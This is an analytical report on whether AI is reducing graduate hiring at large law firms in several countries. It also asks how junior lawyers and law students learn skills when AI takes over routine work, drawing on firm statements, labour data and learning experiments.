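MinterEllison, one of Australia's largest law firms, took 72 graduates in the 2025–26 cycle, down 31% from 104 in the previous one. Rachel Banks, the firm's chief people officer, told The Australian Financial Review that AI was making "some of the more routine work graduates traditionally start on" more efficient, while demand was moving towards complex matters. She said these changes had led the firm to take "a more targeted approach to intake this year" (Robbie, 2026, *AI is coming for BigLaw grads*). Banks also said that client demand remained strong.

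The reporting in May made the statement sound stronger than it was. LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026) wrote that "AI is eating the entry-level lunch". The original article says AI was partly the reason, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Minters breaks the big law silence*. Banks gave two causes and did not say how many of the 32 places each explains. A firm would cut beginners first whether it needed fewer people for routine work or its clients were bringing it harder cases.

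The legal plugin could not have reduced this intake. Australia's 2025–26 financial year began in July 2025, seven months before the plugin's release, and large firms usually choose their graduates well before those graduates start work. If AI did reduce the intake, it was through tools the firm already had or expected.

MinterEllison has since cut jobs elsewhere too. In September it confirmed "a reduction in roles" after a review of its business operations (Doraisamy, 2026, *MinterEllison reduces headcount in business ops function*). The firm may therefore be looking for savings in general, not just in graduate hiring.

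Four other large firms cut their intakes in the same financial year: Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Norton Rose Fulbright, Allens and Mallesons. All four said AI was not the main reason and cited factors such as seasonal variation and earlier over-hiring. Outsiders cannot easily check these explanations. Firms also have a motive for either explanation, because crediting AI makes them look efficient to clients and denying its role avoids scaring off applicants.

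Other firms have changed little. Taylor (2026), in *How AI is changing the way BigLaw firms are training graduates*, asked several of them about their plans:

- Clayton Utz expects about 64 graduates in 2027, down from 72 in 2026. Its chief people officer, Amy Lennox, said the firm had deliberately chosen depth of experience over numbers. She also said that graduates now spend less time on document review and first-pass research, but did not give that as the reason for the smaller intake.
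- Corrs Chambers Westgarth expects around 90, after recent intakes in the 90s.
- Macpherson Kelley plans the same intake for 2027 as in previous years.

Some firms may even be hiring more graduates because of AI. In *Graduate law jobs are changing, not disappearing* (Robbie, 2026), Aloizio Compart, a paralegal with a graduate offer, says that some firms have grown enough because of AI to take on more graduates. This is one person's impression of the market, though it would fit the argument that cheaper or new kinds of legal work create jobs.

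A shortage of work doesn't explain the Australian cuts. Demand for Australian firms' services grew by 4.8% in the first half of the 2025–26 financial year, and Thomson Reuters' *2026 Australia Midyear Update* (2026) found that senior associates and equity partners were working more. Total headcount rose by 4.6%, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Australia Legal Market Midyear Update* (2026). As in the United States, firms were growing while several of the biggest took on fewer beginners.

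### Germany, Switzerland and England

Germany's 100 leading commercial law firms grew by an average of 2.7% in 2025, measured in full-time positions, after 5.7% in 2024. *Legal Market Economics* (Skupin, Schilling et al., 2026), a study from Bucerius Law School in Hamburg, calls this the lowest rate since 2016/17. Slower growth can mean a noticeable cut in hiring, even while firms are still growing. For example, a firm of 100 lawyers that loses ten a year needs about 16 new ones to grow by 5.7%, but about 13, or a fifth fewer, to grow by 2.7%.

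The growth figure covers lawyers at every level. For beginners, Skupin and colleagues report that commercial firms are hiring fewer first-year associates and choosing them more selectively. They link this to AI, but say the lower overall growth could reflect a correction after the rapid expansion of 2024, the economy, or caution about what AI will automate. Medium-sized firms and company legal departments have been getting more applications, so some graduates whom large firms would once have hired may be looking there.

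German graduates, unlike American ones, also stand to benefit from lawyers retiring. About 17.5% of Germany's lawyers will reach 65 by 2029, and nearly half within 15 years. Skupin and colleagues expect the resulting shortage mainly in rural areas and lower-paid positions, which may not appeal to graduates who had hoped to join a large firm in Frankfurt.

There is much less evidence for Switzerland. The Federal Statistical Office surveys university graduates a year after their degree, but only every second year, so people who graduated in 2026 can't appear in its results before the 2027 survey. Firms, courts and authorities each fill their own internship places. A cut by a few large firms in Zurich could therefore go unnoticed for some time. The German figures are only a rough guide to the Swiss market, because Swiss graduates enter it earlier and by a different route.

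In England, large firms usually offer training places about two years ahead, so most trainees who started in autumn 2026 had their offers before the plugin existed. Legal Cheek's *White-collar jobpocalypse* describes much gloom in the legal press but also raises the possibility that AI might increase trainee numbers. Future statistics will need careful reading because the number of traditional training contracts no longer covers everyone on the way to qualifying. Since 2021, candidates have been able to collect their two years of work experience from several employers.

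### Reports that seem to contradict each other

News coverage of the job market for law graduates is mixed. Hall (2026), in *The Law Graduate Reality Check Shows Record Numbers, Fewer Jobs*, contrasts NALP's excellent figures with American graduates who send out many applications and hear nothing. In Germany, *Jobsuche nach dem Jurastudium* (2026), published by the legal news site beck-aktuell, describes the market as robust, but in the same article Katharina Gangnus, a lawyer and recruitment consultant, says that good results in both state examinations no longer give graduates access to every job. In Zhang (2026), *As LLMs enter China's legal profession*, a legal officer in Beijing calls the industry "unwelcoming to inexperienced newcomers".

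| Country | Encouraging | Discouraging | Why both can be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (class of 2025) | 92.8% had a job, the second-highest rate on record | About 2,700 fewer jobs | The class shrank by slightly more |
| Germany (2025 and 2026) | Unemployment of 2.6% | Vacancies stay open longer and employers are choosier | Employers can delay hiring long before unemployment rises |
| China (June 2026) | A database company presents its AI tool as an assistant for lawyers | One legal officer says newcomers are changing careers | Neither statement measures how many graduates find work |

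The German unemployment figure of 2.6% probably covers lawyers of all ages, although the interviewer had asked about beginners. Gangnus adds that more than half of the unemployed are under 35, which only makes sense if the total includes older lawyers. Unemployment among young lawyers may well be higher than 2.6%. Gangnus attributes employers' caution to the economic risk of each new hire, since a beginner takes time to become fully productive.

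The Chinese report is the weakest evidence of these. Its quotation is the most dramatic, but it is one person's view of the industry in a country with hundreds of thousands of lawyers.

### Young workers outside law

If AI were reducing entry-level hiring, it would probably affect other professions as well as law. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US published a report on American white-collar work, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to hires that employers never made rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

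That is consistent with how large law firms can shrink, by leaving vacancies open. But the figure of 1.5 million depends on the trend line, and the gap would be smaller if office employment had been due to grow more slowly anyway. The cause is also uncertain. The starting date, April 2023, came a few months after ChatGPT's release, but it also followed a steep rise in interest rates, which makes borrowing more expensive and leads companies to postpone expansion.

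In a survey of employers, the consultancy Gartner found that almost a quarter of organisations no longer recruit beginners because AI is automating the work (Robbie, 2026, *AI shutting the door on entry-level jobs, Gartner finds*). But managers don't always know why their company is hiring fewer people, and blaming AI makes the company look better than blaming weak sales.

Researchers try to get around this by comparing groups. The simplest method is to compare occupations in which AI can do many tasks with those in which it can do few. Peter McCrory found softer hiring among young workers this way. But software development and finance are both exposed to AI and sensitive to interest rates, so either AI or interest rates could explain a slump in those fields.

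Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger partly avoided this problem by comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't, since all of them face the same interest rates. But firms that buy AI early may differ in other ways, for instance by having hired too many people beforehand. Raymond and Dillon measured a sharp fall in junior hiring among programmers. Their result doesn't have this weakness, so it is the strongest evidence of cause and effect among these studies, though it doesn't cover lawyers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a different result in Denmark, so the effect may also vary by country.

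### What a fall caused by AI would look like

The same approach would work for law firms. Suppose a researcher knew which firms had adopted AI and how many graduates and experienced lawyers each one hired. The effect of AI on beginners would then be roughly

(change in graduate hiring at adopters − change at other firms) − (change in experienced hiring at adopters − change at other firms)

In an invented example, firms with AI cut graduate hiring by 20% and other firms cut it by 8%, while both increase experienced hiring by 5%. The difference between the two kinds of firm is −12 percentage points for graduates and zero for experienced lawyers, so AI would account for about 12 of the 20 points. A bad economy would reduce hiring at both kinds of firm, so comparing them would remove its effect. A firm that was simply shrinking would also hire fewer experienced lawyers, so subtracting the difference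 in experienced hiring would remove that effect too.

The published intake figures don't separate firms by how much they use AI, so for now we can only judge possible causes by how well they fit the overall pattern.

| Possible cause | What it would look like | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Fewer beginners but not fewer experienced lawyers, while the workload holds up; the largest cuts where firms use AI most | The first part fits the US and Australia; the second is unknown |
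| Correction of over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 | Cuts from about 2023 that end once the surplus has gone | Fits the start of the American decline, and several Australian firms name it |
| Higher interest rates and a weak economy | Less work and less hiring at every level of experience | Total US associate hiring fell in 2025, but firms have plenty of work |
| Public hiring cuts | Losses mainly in government and organisations that depend on its money | Very clear in the US |
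| Offshoring | Jobs disappear at home and appear at the same firm in a cheaper country | Visible among support staff, with little sign of it among graduate lawyers |
| More graduates | Steady hiring but a lower employment rate | Not in the US class of 2025, which was smaller |

AI and offshoring can both play a part in the same job cuts. Clifford Chance, a large international firm, made about 50 support staff in London redundant and named AI as one factor, but it was also doing more work in countries such as Poland and India. The jobs were in areas such as finance and personnel, so the cuts are weak evidence about the outlook for trainee lawyers.

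Timing is the best argument against AI as the main cause of the decline in summer offers in the United States. Offers were already at a 30-year low in 2023, when law firms had barely begun to use generative AI and still had too many associates from the boom. Some large firms also raised their starting salary from $225,000 to $235,000 in June 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected to need far fewer new lawyers soon.

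The best argument that AI is holding down graduate intakes is that they are flat or falling while workloads and headcounts grow. Over-hiring explains why firms cut back in 2023 and 2024, but it becomes a less convincing explanation each year, since associates from the 2021 and 2022 intakes have had time to leave or move up. Gray, NALP's executive director, leaves open whether the fall is a temporary correction or a structural change that generative AI has helped to cause. She points out that employment of graduates in business is also at its lowest level in 35 years.

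A few years of smaller intakes don't necessarily mean a permanent decline, even if the cause is structural. Gray compares the current fall with one in 2015, when law firms changed their hiring because of new technology and competition from cheaper providers. The largest firms had hired just over 3,950 graduates from the class of 2014, and ten years later they hired about 7,100. A similar recovery isn't guaranteed this time, because current AI can do far more of a beginner's work than the software of 2015 could.

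On the evidence so far, AI has probably reduced graduate hiring at some large firms, but over-hiring and public spending cuts explain more of the American decline. The class of 2028 is a better test of AI's effect because large firms began recruiting it after the plugin appeared. But according to Leipold, it is also the largest class to enter American law schools in 13 years, so its employment rate could fall even if firms hire as many graduates as before. Comparing the number of first-year associates large firms hire in autumn 2028 with the number of experienced lawyers they hire that year will be more informative than the employment rate.

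## How beginners learn when AI does their first tasks

Anyone who reviews an AI's report on a contract has to notice what is missing from the report. Lawyers have traditionally learned this by writing such reports and having a senior lawyer correct them. If AI now writes the reports, firms may be asking beginners to check work they have never learned to do.

In 2025, Sebastian Dötterl, who has taught a seminar in Munich in which law students must use AI, argued that nothing is routine to a beginner. He says research and drafting teach precision, how to spot a legal problem and how to sort through a mass of information, and that people who skip that stage can't step straight into a strategic role. He therefore objects to the common view that AI will take over the routine work and leave people the complex, strategic work. In his view, students have to work hard at skills that AI already has,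 or they won't be able to catch its mistakes.

Ng (2026), a partner at the large firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, writes in *If AI does the junior work* that juniors learned on the job because clients paid for their work, and seniors corrected it because the client needed it to be right, so nobody had to organise the teaching separately. In a second article, *AI is Removing the Work that Taught Lawyers how to Become Lawyers*, Ng (2026) adds that beginners doing research had to tell a useful authority from one that only looked relevant.

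There is some evidence that checking AI takes expertise. Brookings, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which consultants used AI on a task it couldn't solve. Their performance fell by about 19 percentage points, because they didn't know the subject well enough to see that the AI's confident answers were wrong.

People may also learn to check AI's work by running into its errors. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. But fabricated citations are the easiest errors to discover, and students can't learn this way from errors they never notice, such as a missing exception to a rule.

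### Why a firm may stop training people it will need

Training a beginner costs a firm partners' time and hours it can't bill. The beginner's routine work used to pay for much of this. A single firm gains from training if

chance that the beginner stays × value of a trained lawyer > cost of training − income from the beginner's routine work

In an invented example, training a beginner costs $200,000, a trained lawyer is worth $300,000 to whoever employs them, and half of the beginners leave as soon as they are trained.

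| | Beginner does routine work | AI does routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Income from the beginner's routine work | $150,000 | $0 |
| Average value to the firm that trains | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Result for that firm | +$100,000 | −$50,000 |
| Result for all firms together | +$250,000 | +$100,000 |

In the second column, training is still worthwhile for the profession as a whole, because the lawyers who leave are just as useful to their next employer. But the firm that trained them loses money and would do better to hire associates trained by another firm.

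This could correct itself in several ways. If more than two thirds of beginners stayed, training would pay for itself again. Firms could also pay beginners less, or make them repay part of their training costs if they leave early. If trained associates became scarce enough to be worth more than $400,000 each, even a firm that loses half of them would gain from training.

The problem is probably most serious in the United States, where beginners depend most on their first employer for practical training. In Germany and Switzerland, courts and public authorities provide some of that training.

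### How much routine work teaches

Some routine work teaches little. Logan Brown's first task at a big firm was to check that signature lines were the same length, and Shannon Capone Kirk spent weeks putting Post-it notes on documents. An associate probably learns most of what there is to learn from such tasks in the first few days.

In Ng's account, much of the learning came from drafts that came back covered in comments. That suggests beginners need to form a view and hear why it is wrong, which doesn't require hundreds of hours of document review. But the number of documents they read may still matter, because somebody who has read 200 supply contracts knows what a normal one looks like and may notice an odd clause without being able to say why.

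The effect of AI on how beginners learn is hard to test directly because a lawyer's training takes years. The experiments so far have lasted from a single session to a few months. They measure whether people who have worked with AI do better or worse once they no longer have it.

### What lawyers and law students keep

In the most relevant trial, the economist David Autor and colleagues gave an AI tool to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. According to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, after 90 days with the tool those lawyers' work was 0.38 standard deviations better than that of the lawyers without it, enough to lift an average lawyer above about 65% of the group without AI. Junior lawyers gained the most.

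All the lawyers then worked without AI. Those who had used it earlier still did better than the rest, by 0.32 standard deviations, so the tool had not made them worse on average. But almost all of the lasting advantage was among senior lawyers, who did better by 0.45 standard deviations. Among juniors who had used AI, more did well and more did badly.

Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise to turn AI's help into a lasting skill. Their evidence is the best support so far for Dötterl's argument because it comes from practising lawyers, but it doesn't show that AI harmed the average junior. The tool alone can't explain the effect, because Autor's trial registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes training in how to use it as part of the programme. The registration also lists Google, which sells AI, among the investigators' affiliations.

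Law students did better than the junior patent lawyers. In the Minnesota trial, one of two groups used AI to summarise the legal materials, then both groups wrote an analysis without it. The group that had used AI wrote better analyses, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors who ran the trial, said in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that AI had given those students a stronger understanding of the legal framework.

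The two results are compatible because the students were building on work they had just done with AI, and a good summary could help them even if they had not become better at summarising. The Minnesota professors themselves, quoted on the website Midwest Frontier AI, warn that new lawyers who delegate too much may never learn "to sit with a hard question".

### Asking for an explanation or for the answer

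Some experiments outside law find that AI helps people learn and others find that it hurts, and much of the difference seems to depend on what people ask AI to do. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the computer rooms allowed AI. Students in those rooms scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They had spent a little less time writing and more time reading and searching, which is mild evidence against the idea that producing text is always the best way to learn.

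Most of the students who used AI had it explain things, and they still did better than the control group a week later. Students who had AI write for them handed in better essays that day, but had no such advantage when they wrote the next one alone. But only 9% of AI users did this, probably fewer than ten people.

Other researchers found a loss on average:

- Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn a new programming library. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a test without it and weren't significantly faster, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Participants who delegated to the AI scored lowest.
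- *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved performance at first and lowered it afterwards. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.
- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked.
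- After ChatGPT's release, students finished maths word problems faster at home but did worse on them in supervised tests, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026).

In all these studies, people chose how to use the AI, or in the puzzle study, whether to use it at all. Weaker or less interested people may be more likely to ask for the answer, and they would have done worse anyway. This makes the contrast between asking for explanations and asking for answers less certain, although it appears in several experiments.

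An associate has a stronger reason than a student to ask AI for an answer instead of an explanation. When a partner needs a report on 40 leases by the evening, an associate who stops to have AI explain each unusual clause will finish later than one who doesn't. Firms that measure associates by output may therefore lead them to use AI in the way that teaches them least.

### Whether other training can teach better

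Some people won't miss the old apprenticeship of routine work. In the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, Jordan Furlong, a Canadian legal analyst, says that learning to win clients' trust is better than "all the hourly grunt writing work" he did as a lawyer. One advantage for beginners would be that interviewing clients and judging what they need are among the things AI does worst. But clients who pay several hundred dollars an hour may not want beginners to practise on them.

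Simulated cases avoid that problem. In a study in *AI Cosmos* (2026), a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing tested one form of simulation on students preparing for the bar examination. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used the same model with instructions to act as a teacher, and the third worked through scenarios in which several AI agents played different roles. Each group had 37 students in the final analysis.

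| | Ordinary chatbot | AI teacher | Scenario with several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain on a 100-point test | 15.7 | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| Gain after about four weeks (18 students per group) | 14.7 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Exchanges with the AI | 29.6 | 29.2 | 51.0 |

Students in the scenarios typed about as much in total as the others, but in shorter turns, so they got responses more often. Immediately after the lessons, their lead was statistically significant over the chatbot group but not over the AI teacher group. After four weeks, the differences were too small to rule out chance with so few students. The scenarios helped mainly with multiple-choice questions about cases. On written answers, which are closer to a lawyer's work, all three groups improved by similar amounts.

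The Tsinghua team was testing its own product, and every group used AI, so the trial can't show whether simulation works better than a year of real drafts and corrections. Employers' pilots provide even less evidence. Six firms have tried a simulator called DepoSim, and the accounting network KPMG has built one for tax work, but according to The Signal, the published figures cover only how satisfied people were.

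Ng suggests a less technical approach, in which juniors meet clients earlier, watch experienced lawyers handle disagreements, and defend a view aloud instead of only handing in a document. Seniors would explain their reasoning as well as correct the result. "Reviewing improves the work. Coaching improves the professional", Ng writes, adding that this may make the office more important again.

Clients used to pay for the reviewing, but coaching takes up time that partners could bill. In an invented example, if a partner who bills $1,000 an hour coaches each of three associates for one hour a week, 48 weeks a year, the firm gives up as much as $144,000 of billable time. Smaller intakes would at least let partners spend more time with each beginner, if they chose to.

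### What employers have changed

*Tech-Ausbildung, aber wie?* (Bartels, 2026) names Freshfields, Osborne Clarke, Linklaters and the legal department of Siemens as the leaders in Germany in training young lawyers to use technology. They offer a full curriculum and connect it to daily work. But this teaches beginners how to use AI, which is different from teaching them the law that AI now handles for them. Many firms are discussing how to teach that law, but Bartels writes that none has found a convincing solution.

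One option is for firms to reserve hours for learning and count them towards an associate's billing target. The associate in the earlier example bills $400 an hour, of which clients pay 90%, so 100 reserved hours would cost the firm $36,000 a year if it could otherwise have sold them. If AI already does 300 hours of the associate's former work and no other paid work has filled that time, the 100 hours cost the firm no revenue. Firms with too little work for their juniors can therefore train them at the lowest cost, though they are also under the most pressure to cut jobs.

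Firms have also created new jobs that combine law and technology. A legal AI architect, for instance, designs how AI fits into a firm's work. Other jobs involve managing legal software products or organising the work of a legal department. Ohrendorf (2026) calls these jobs "legal connectors" in *Neue Rollen in Kanzleien*. Some of the people who hold them have passed both German state examinations, while others have passed one or neither. Ohrendorf cites a Bucerius Law School survey in which 83.7% of respondents from law firms with more than 200 staff said their firm employed legal tech specialists, and 76.7% said it employed software developers.

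These percentages show how common such jobs are among large firms. A firm with one specialist counts as much as a firm with fifty, so a graduate can't use the figures to work out how many jobs exist. Many of these jobs may also go to developers instead of lawyers.

Ohrendorf warns that the new roles may lack a path to promotion. The traditional goal in a law firm is partnership, which usually depends on bringing in clients, and someone who builds tools for other lawyers may have none. But Bartels reports that Freshfields and CMS Hasche Sigle became the first German firms to promote people to partner mainly for their work in legal technology, and expects firms to develop careers outside the lawyers' track next. Until they do, graduates who take such a job should ask what position it could lead to.

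### What universities are changing

Universities have to teach students to use AI without letting it replace their own learning. Some critics think they are moving too slowly. *Law Schools Must Move Faster on Teaching AI in Legal Practice* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) argues that schools that don't teach the new tools are neglecting a core obligation.

The most detailed German proposal is the 2026 *Hamburger Protokoll* (Hamburg Protocol), which Bauermeister, Grünberger and Pesch drew up after a workshop with teachers, students, examiners, judges, lawyers and technology companies. Not all the participants agreed with it, and the three present it as a basis for discussion. They want graduates to have legal, technological and communication skills, and above all to be able to judge whether a statement from a person or a machine holds up.

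They compare four ways of fitting this into a degree that is already too full:

| Model | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Teachers use AI in existing courses | Depends on each teacher's knowledge and interest |
| Lecture series | Experts teach technology over several terms, alongside the existing courses | Students may stop coming |
| Preparatory course | Compulsory units at the start of the degree and during the basic courses | Students may learn to use AI before they can think like lawyers |
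| Spiral | Legal and technological skills grow together from the first year to the fourth | Faculties have to cut examination material |

The proposed examinations would change what students practise. Bauermeister and colleagues would keep supervised examinations without aids, but students would solve a case in fewer of them. In some of the others, students would analyse a judgment or find and correct errors in AI-written text. An oral defence could count for 40% to 100% of the mark for a paper written at home, because the paper alone no longer proves that the student did the thinking. Students could also submit a portfolio with research logs, outlines and earlier drafts.

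Finding errors in an AI's text is close to what a junior lawyer will have to do, so this proposal addresses the training problem most directly. But an examination only tests the skill, and students still have to learn it somewhere. Oral examinations also take far more staff time, and universities are facing cuts. Bauermeister and colleagues point out that oral examiners have shown bias, particularly against minorities.

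German law faculties differ widely in what AI use they allow. Claudia Jandek, a legal technology specialist, compared the rules at all 47 and reported in beck-aktuell's *KI-Regeln an 47 Jurafakultäten* (2026) that many were changing while she collected them. The rules come from both faculties and individual professors. Jandek thinks general bans ignore reality. Würzburg plans to cover AI in a compulsory lecture from summer 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

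Bucerius Law School, EBS and the universities of Leipzig and Hannover have gone further. They announced in September that students would get free access to Harvey, a commercial product, from the winter semester of 2026, with training by the company's staff. The dean in Leipzig says this gives rich and poor students the same tools. That addresses the Hamburg Protocol's concern about unequal access, since universities generally can't afford specialised legal AI, while some students can get it through their families.

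Bauermeister and colleagues also warn against training students only on American systems, yet Bucerius, whose president Grünberger is one of the three authors, has now joined the programme of Harvey, an American company. beck-aktuell's *KI-Anbieter Harvey drängt in deutsche Hörsäle* (2026) notes that Harvey benefits if future lawyers get used to its product early, and that it is unclear whether the institutions will renew after the first year. So far there are only announcements, and no evidence on whether the students learn more.

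Harvey's four German partners were its first in continental Europe, so no Swiss faculty belonged to the programme when it was announced. Swiss faculties can change their examinations more freely than German ones, because they set the examinations for their own degrees, while German students have to prepare for a state examination. A Swiss faculty could introduce oral defences or papers on AI's errors without waiting for a ministry. Finding out how far each faculty has done so would require a comparison like Jandek's.

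## Crowded law programmes and the choice facing students

A student who began a law degree in Switzerland in autumn 2026 can expect to practise as a lawyer from about 2032. Anthropic's plugin prompted SRF to ask law students in February whether AI would take over the work young lawyers start on. For a student starting that autumn, the question is about the early 2030s, by which time the plugin will probably be obsolete and law firms may have changed their hiring plans several times.

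### Six years between enrolment and practice

The quickest routes from school to legal practice take five to seven years. For someone who starts university in autumn 2026, they look like this:

| Country | End of university | End of practical training | Earliest year of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| England (solicitor) | 2029 | 2031 | 2031 |
| Switzerland | 2031 | 2032 | 2032 |
| Germany | 2031 | 2033 | 2033 |
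| United States | 2033 | None in nearly all states | 2033 |

Americans who already have a bachelor's degree and started law school in 2026 will finish in 2029.

Many students take longer. In *Alles bleibt so, wie es ist?!*, Zoe Schomburgk reports starting a law degree in Passau in 2018 and passing the first state examination in summer 2025. Schomburgk enrolled four years before ChatGPT was released, and along the way started a bachelor's degree in legal technology, then went to Lisbon for a master's. Anyone on that timetable who still wants to become a lawyer in Germany must then complete the two-year *Referendariat*, and so enters practice about ten years after enrolling.

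The last of the best-known forecasts expires in January 2031, before this year's Swiss beginners qualify. Students have to choose a subject before they know whether the forecasts were right, but in Switzerland they don't have to commit to the whole route. They finish the bachelor's degree in 2029 and can then decide whether a law master's and the bar still look worthwhile. German students have fewer such exit points, although some universities now award a bachelor's degree along the way.

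The delay also makes it risky to choose a subject by how today's graduates are faring. A bad job market puts off school leavers, so few people graduate some years later, perhaps just when employers want them again. Economists call this pattern a cobweb. In an invented example, 1,000 students normally start law each year and employers hire 1,000 beginners. Then employers cut hiring to 700, and only 800 students start. If hiring has returned to 1,000 when those students qualify, employers will be 200 people short. If AI has reduced hiring to 500, then 300 of the 800 will find no job, even though their class is small.

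Students can find out early how many people are likely to graduate with them, but nobody can say how many jobs there will be. The American class of 2025 started law school in autumn 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's release, and later benefited from being smaller than the class before it.

### Whether law programmes are crowded

A law programme can be crowded because it has too many students for its teachers, or because it produces more graduates than employers want. Germany has some shortage of law teachers but, so far, little surplus of law graduates.

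*Reformbedarf im Jurastudium* (Effer-Uhe, 2025) reports that the number of people starting law in Germany has been falling for about ten years. The statistic counts only those who start in a winter semester, and includes business law students who will never sit a state examination. About 95% of law students were aiming for the state examination in the mid-1990s, compared with about 80% today. Even if the total number of students had stayed the same, there would be 16% fewer future candidates.

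The fall has hardly affected the number of people passing the examinations yet. The Hamburg bar association (RAK Hamburg) reports in *Ergebnisse der juristischen Prüfungen 2023 (bundesweit)* (2025) that 9,338 people passed the first state examination in 2018, 8,730 in 2021 and 9,217 in 2023. In 2023, 8,358 people passed the second state examination, which allowed them to become lawyers or judges.

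That is not many compared with the number of lawyers nearing 65. Germany had 167,547 lawyers on 1 January 2026, according to BRAK's *Mitglieder und Fachanwaltsstatistik zum 01.01.2026* (2026), the membership figures of the German Federal Bar. If the Bucerius study is right that 17.5% of them will reach 65 by 2029, that is about 29,000 people. At the 2023 rate, about 33,000 people would pass the second examination in four years, and courts, authorities and companies recruit from the same group. The comparison is rough, because many lawyers work past 65 and a firm that uses AI may not replace everyone who leaves.

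Effer-Uhe concludes that Germany needs more law graduates, though he concedes that AI has recently reduced demand for lawyers at least somewhat. He is the founding dean of the law faculty at a private university in Berlin, which has to attract students. But the evidence that the courts have a recruitment problem doesn't rest on his opinion. In some eastern states, nearly 40% of judges and prosecutors will retire by 2030, because those states filled many posts within a few years after 1990.

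The timing of these retirements favours people who are already well into their studies. Someone who started in 2026 won't pass the second examination before 2033, by which time the states may have given many of the posts to people in their early thirties who will keep them for decades. If the states fail to fill the posts, the shortage will remain.

Individual German faculties can still be crowded. Effer-Uhe wants more places in sought-after cities such as Hamburg and Munich so that faculties there can lower their admission requirements, and he regrets that Dresden and Rostock closed their state examination programmes. Hamburg's law faculty, however, is to leave posts vacant and cut courses from 2027, according to beck-aktuell's *Offener Brief aus Hamburg* (2026). Lawyers, judges, notaries and students have protested in an open letter. Having fewer teachers can make a faculty more crowded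 even while the number of students falls.

In Switzerland, anyone with a Matura, the certificate from an academic secondary school, can enrol in law, and university examinations then determine who continues. First-year lectures can therefore be full without as many graduates later looking for work. Basel's figures are modest, with roughly 1,100 law students, or about 8% of the university's 13,707 students, according to Universität Basel's *Studierende im Überblick* (2025). Universität Basel's *Abschlüsse nach Fachrichtung* (2026) lists 123 bachelor's degrees, 129 master's degrees and 15 doctorates awarded by the law faculty in 2025.

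Swiss universities as a whole are growing, which may explain part of the impression of crowding. Basel had 2.9% more students in autumn 2025 than a year earlier. The University of Lucerne reports that it grew from 3,155 students in autumn 2020 to 4,131 in autumn 2025. These figures are weak evidence about law because they cover all subjects, and Lucerne also has young faculties for health and psychology.

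The United States is the clearest example of crowded law programmes, because its class of 2028, which started in autumn 2025, is unusually large. Most of these students applied before Amodei's forecast of May 2025 made headlines, so the size of the class doesn't show that they dismissed his warning. They will face far more competitors for jobs than the class of 2025 did.

| Country | Too many students for the teaching on offer? | More graduates than jobs? |
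|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Plausible in first-year lectures | No good evidence either way |
| Germany | In some cities, and cuts may make it worse | Not overall, though large firms have become choosier |
| United States | Large intake in 2025 | Not for the class of 2025; a real risk for the class of 2028 |

### What "affected" means for 850,000 Swiss jobs

In June 2026 SRF's *Studie zeigt* reported that AI strongly affects 850,000 jobs in Switzerland, about 28% of the three million that the study examined. Most are office jobs, especially in administration, but also in insurance, banking and law. Together they pay 80 billion francs a year, or about 94,000 francs per job.

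"Affected" means that the work changes, and SRF warns against reading the figure as a forecast of job cuts. The term covers an associate who loses a job to Claude as well as one who keeps it, drafts contracts twice as fast and gets a rise. The study therefore can't show which of the two forecasts for lawyers is right. SRF rounded the 28% to "a quarter" in its title, while the sponsor called it nearly one in three in its press release. The study covered only three million jobs, although more than five million people work in Switzerland.

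Angestellte Schweiz, an employees' association, funds Einstain, the think tank that did the analysis. The association wants a national AI training campaign and suggests a fund for it, paid for from productivity gains. A large number of affected jobs helps that case. But the employees' side agrees with Patrick Chuard-Keller, chief economist of the Swiss Employers' Association, that strongly affected occupations won't automatically lose jobs. Employers like to sound reassuring about job cuts, so this view is credible mainly because the employees' side shares it.

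Both sides point to a coming shortage of workers. Between 2023 and 2029, 788,000 people in Switzerland reach retirement age and only 640,000 young people enter the labour market, which leaves a gap of 148,000. This offers lawyers limited reassurance, because law graduates can't fill vacancies in fields such as nursing.

The shortage is uneven, according to data from the job portal jobs.ch reported in Bilanz's *Angst vor KI* (2026). Hospitals now find it eight times harder to recruit a nurse than three years ago, but there were a third fewer advertisements for entry-level jobs in 2025 than in 2019 to 2022. The portal analysed 7.3 million advertisements and names AI as the main reason for the fall. That is a bold conclusion to draw from advertisements, since the earlier period includes the hiring boom after the pandemic. The data cover all occupations, and the fields named as hardest hit are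 administration, banking, marketing and IT.

### What students worry about

Law students in Germany worry about AI, but they worry more about their examinations. In September 2026 the learning app Jurafuchs surveyed 1,592 of its users, who were law students or in the *Referendariat*. beck-aktuell's *Psychische Belastung durch Jura* (2026) reports these answers, among others:

| Worry about the future | Share of respondents |
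|---|---|
| Failing the state examination | 67.4% |
| Not finding the kind of job they want | 55.9% |
| Missing a *Prädikat*, the high grade that many employers ask for | 55.8% |
| Their own financial security | 42.8% |
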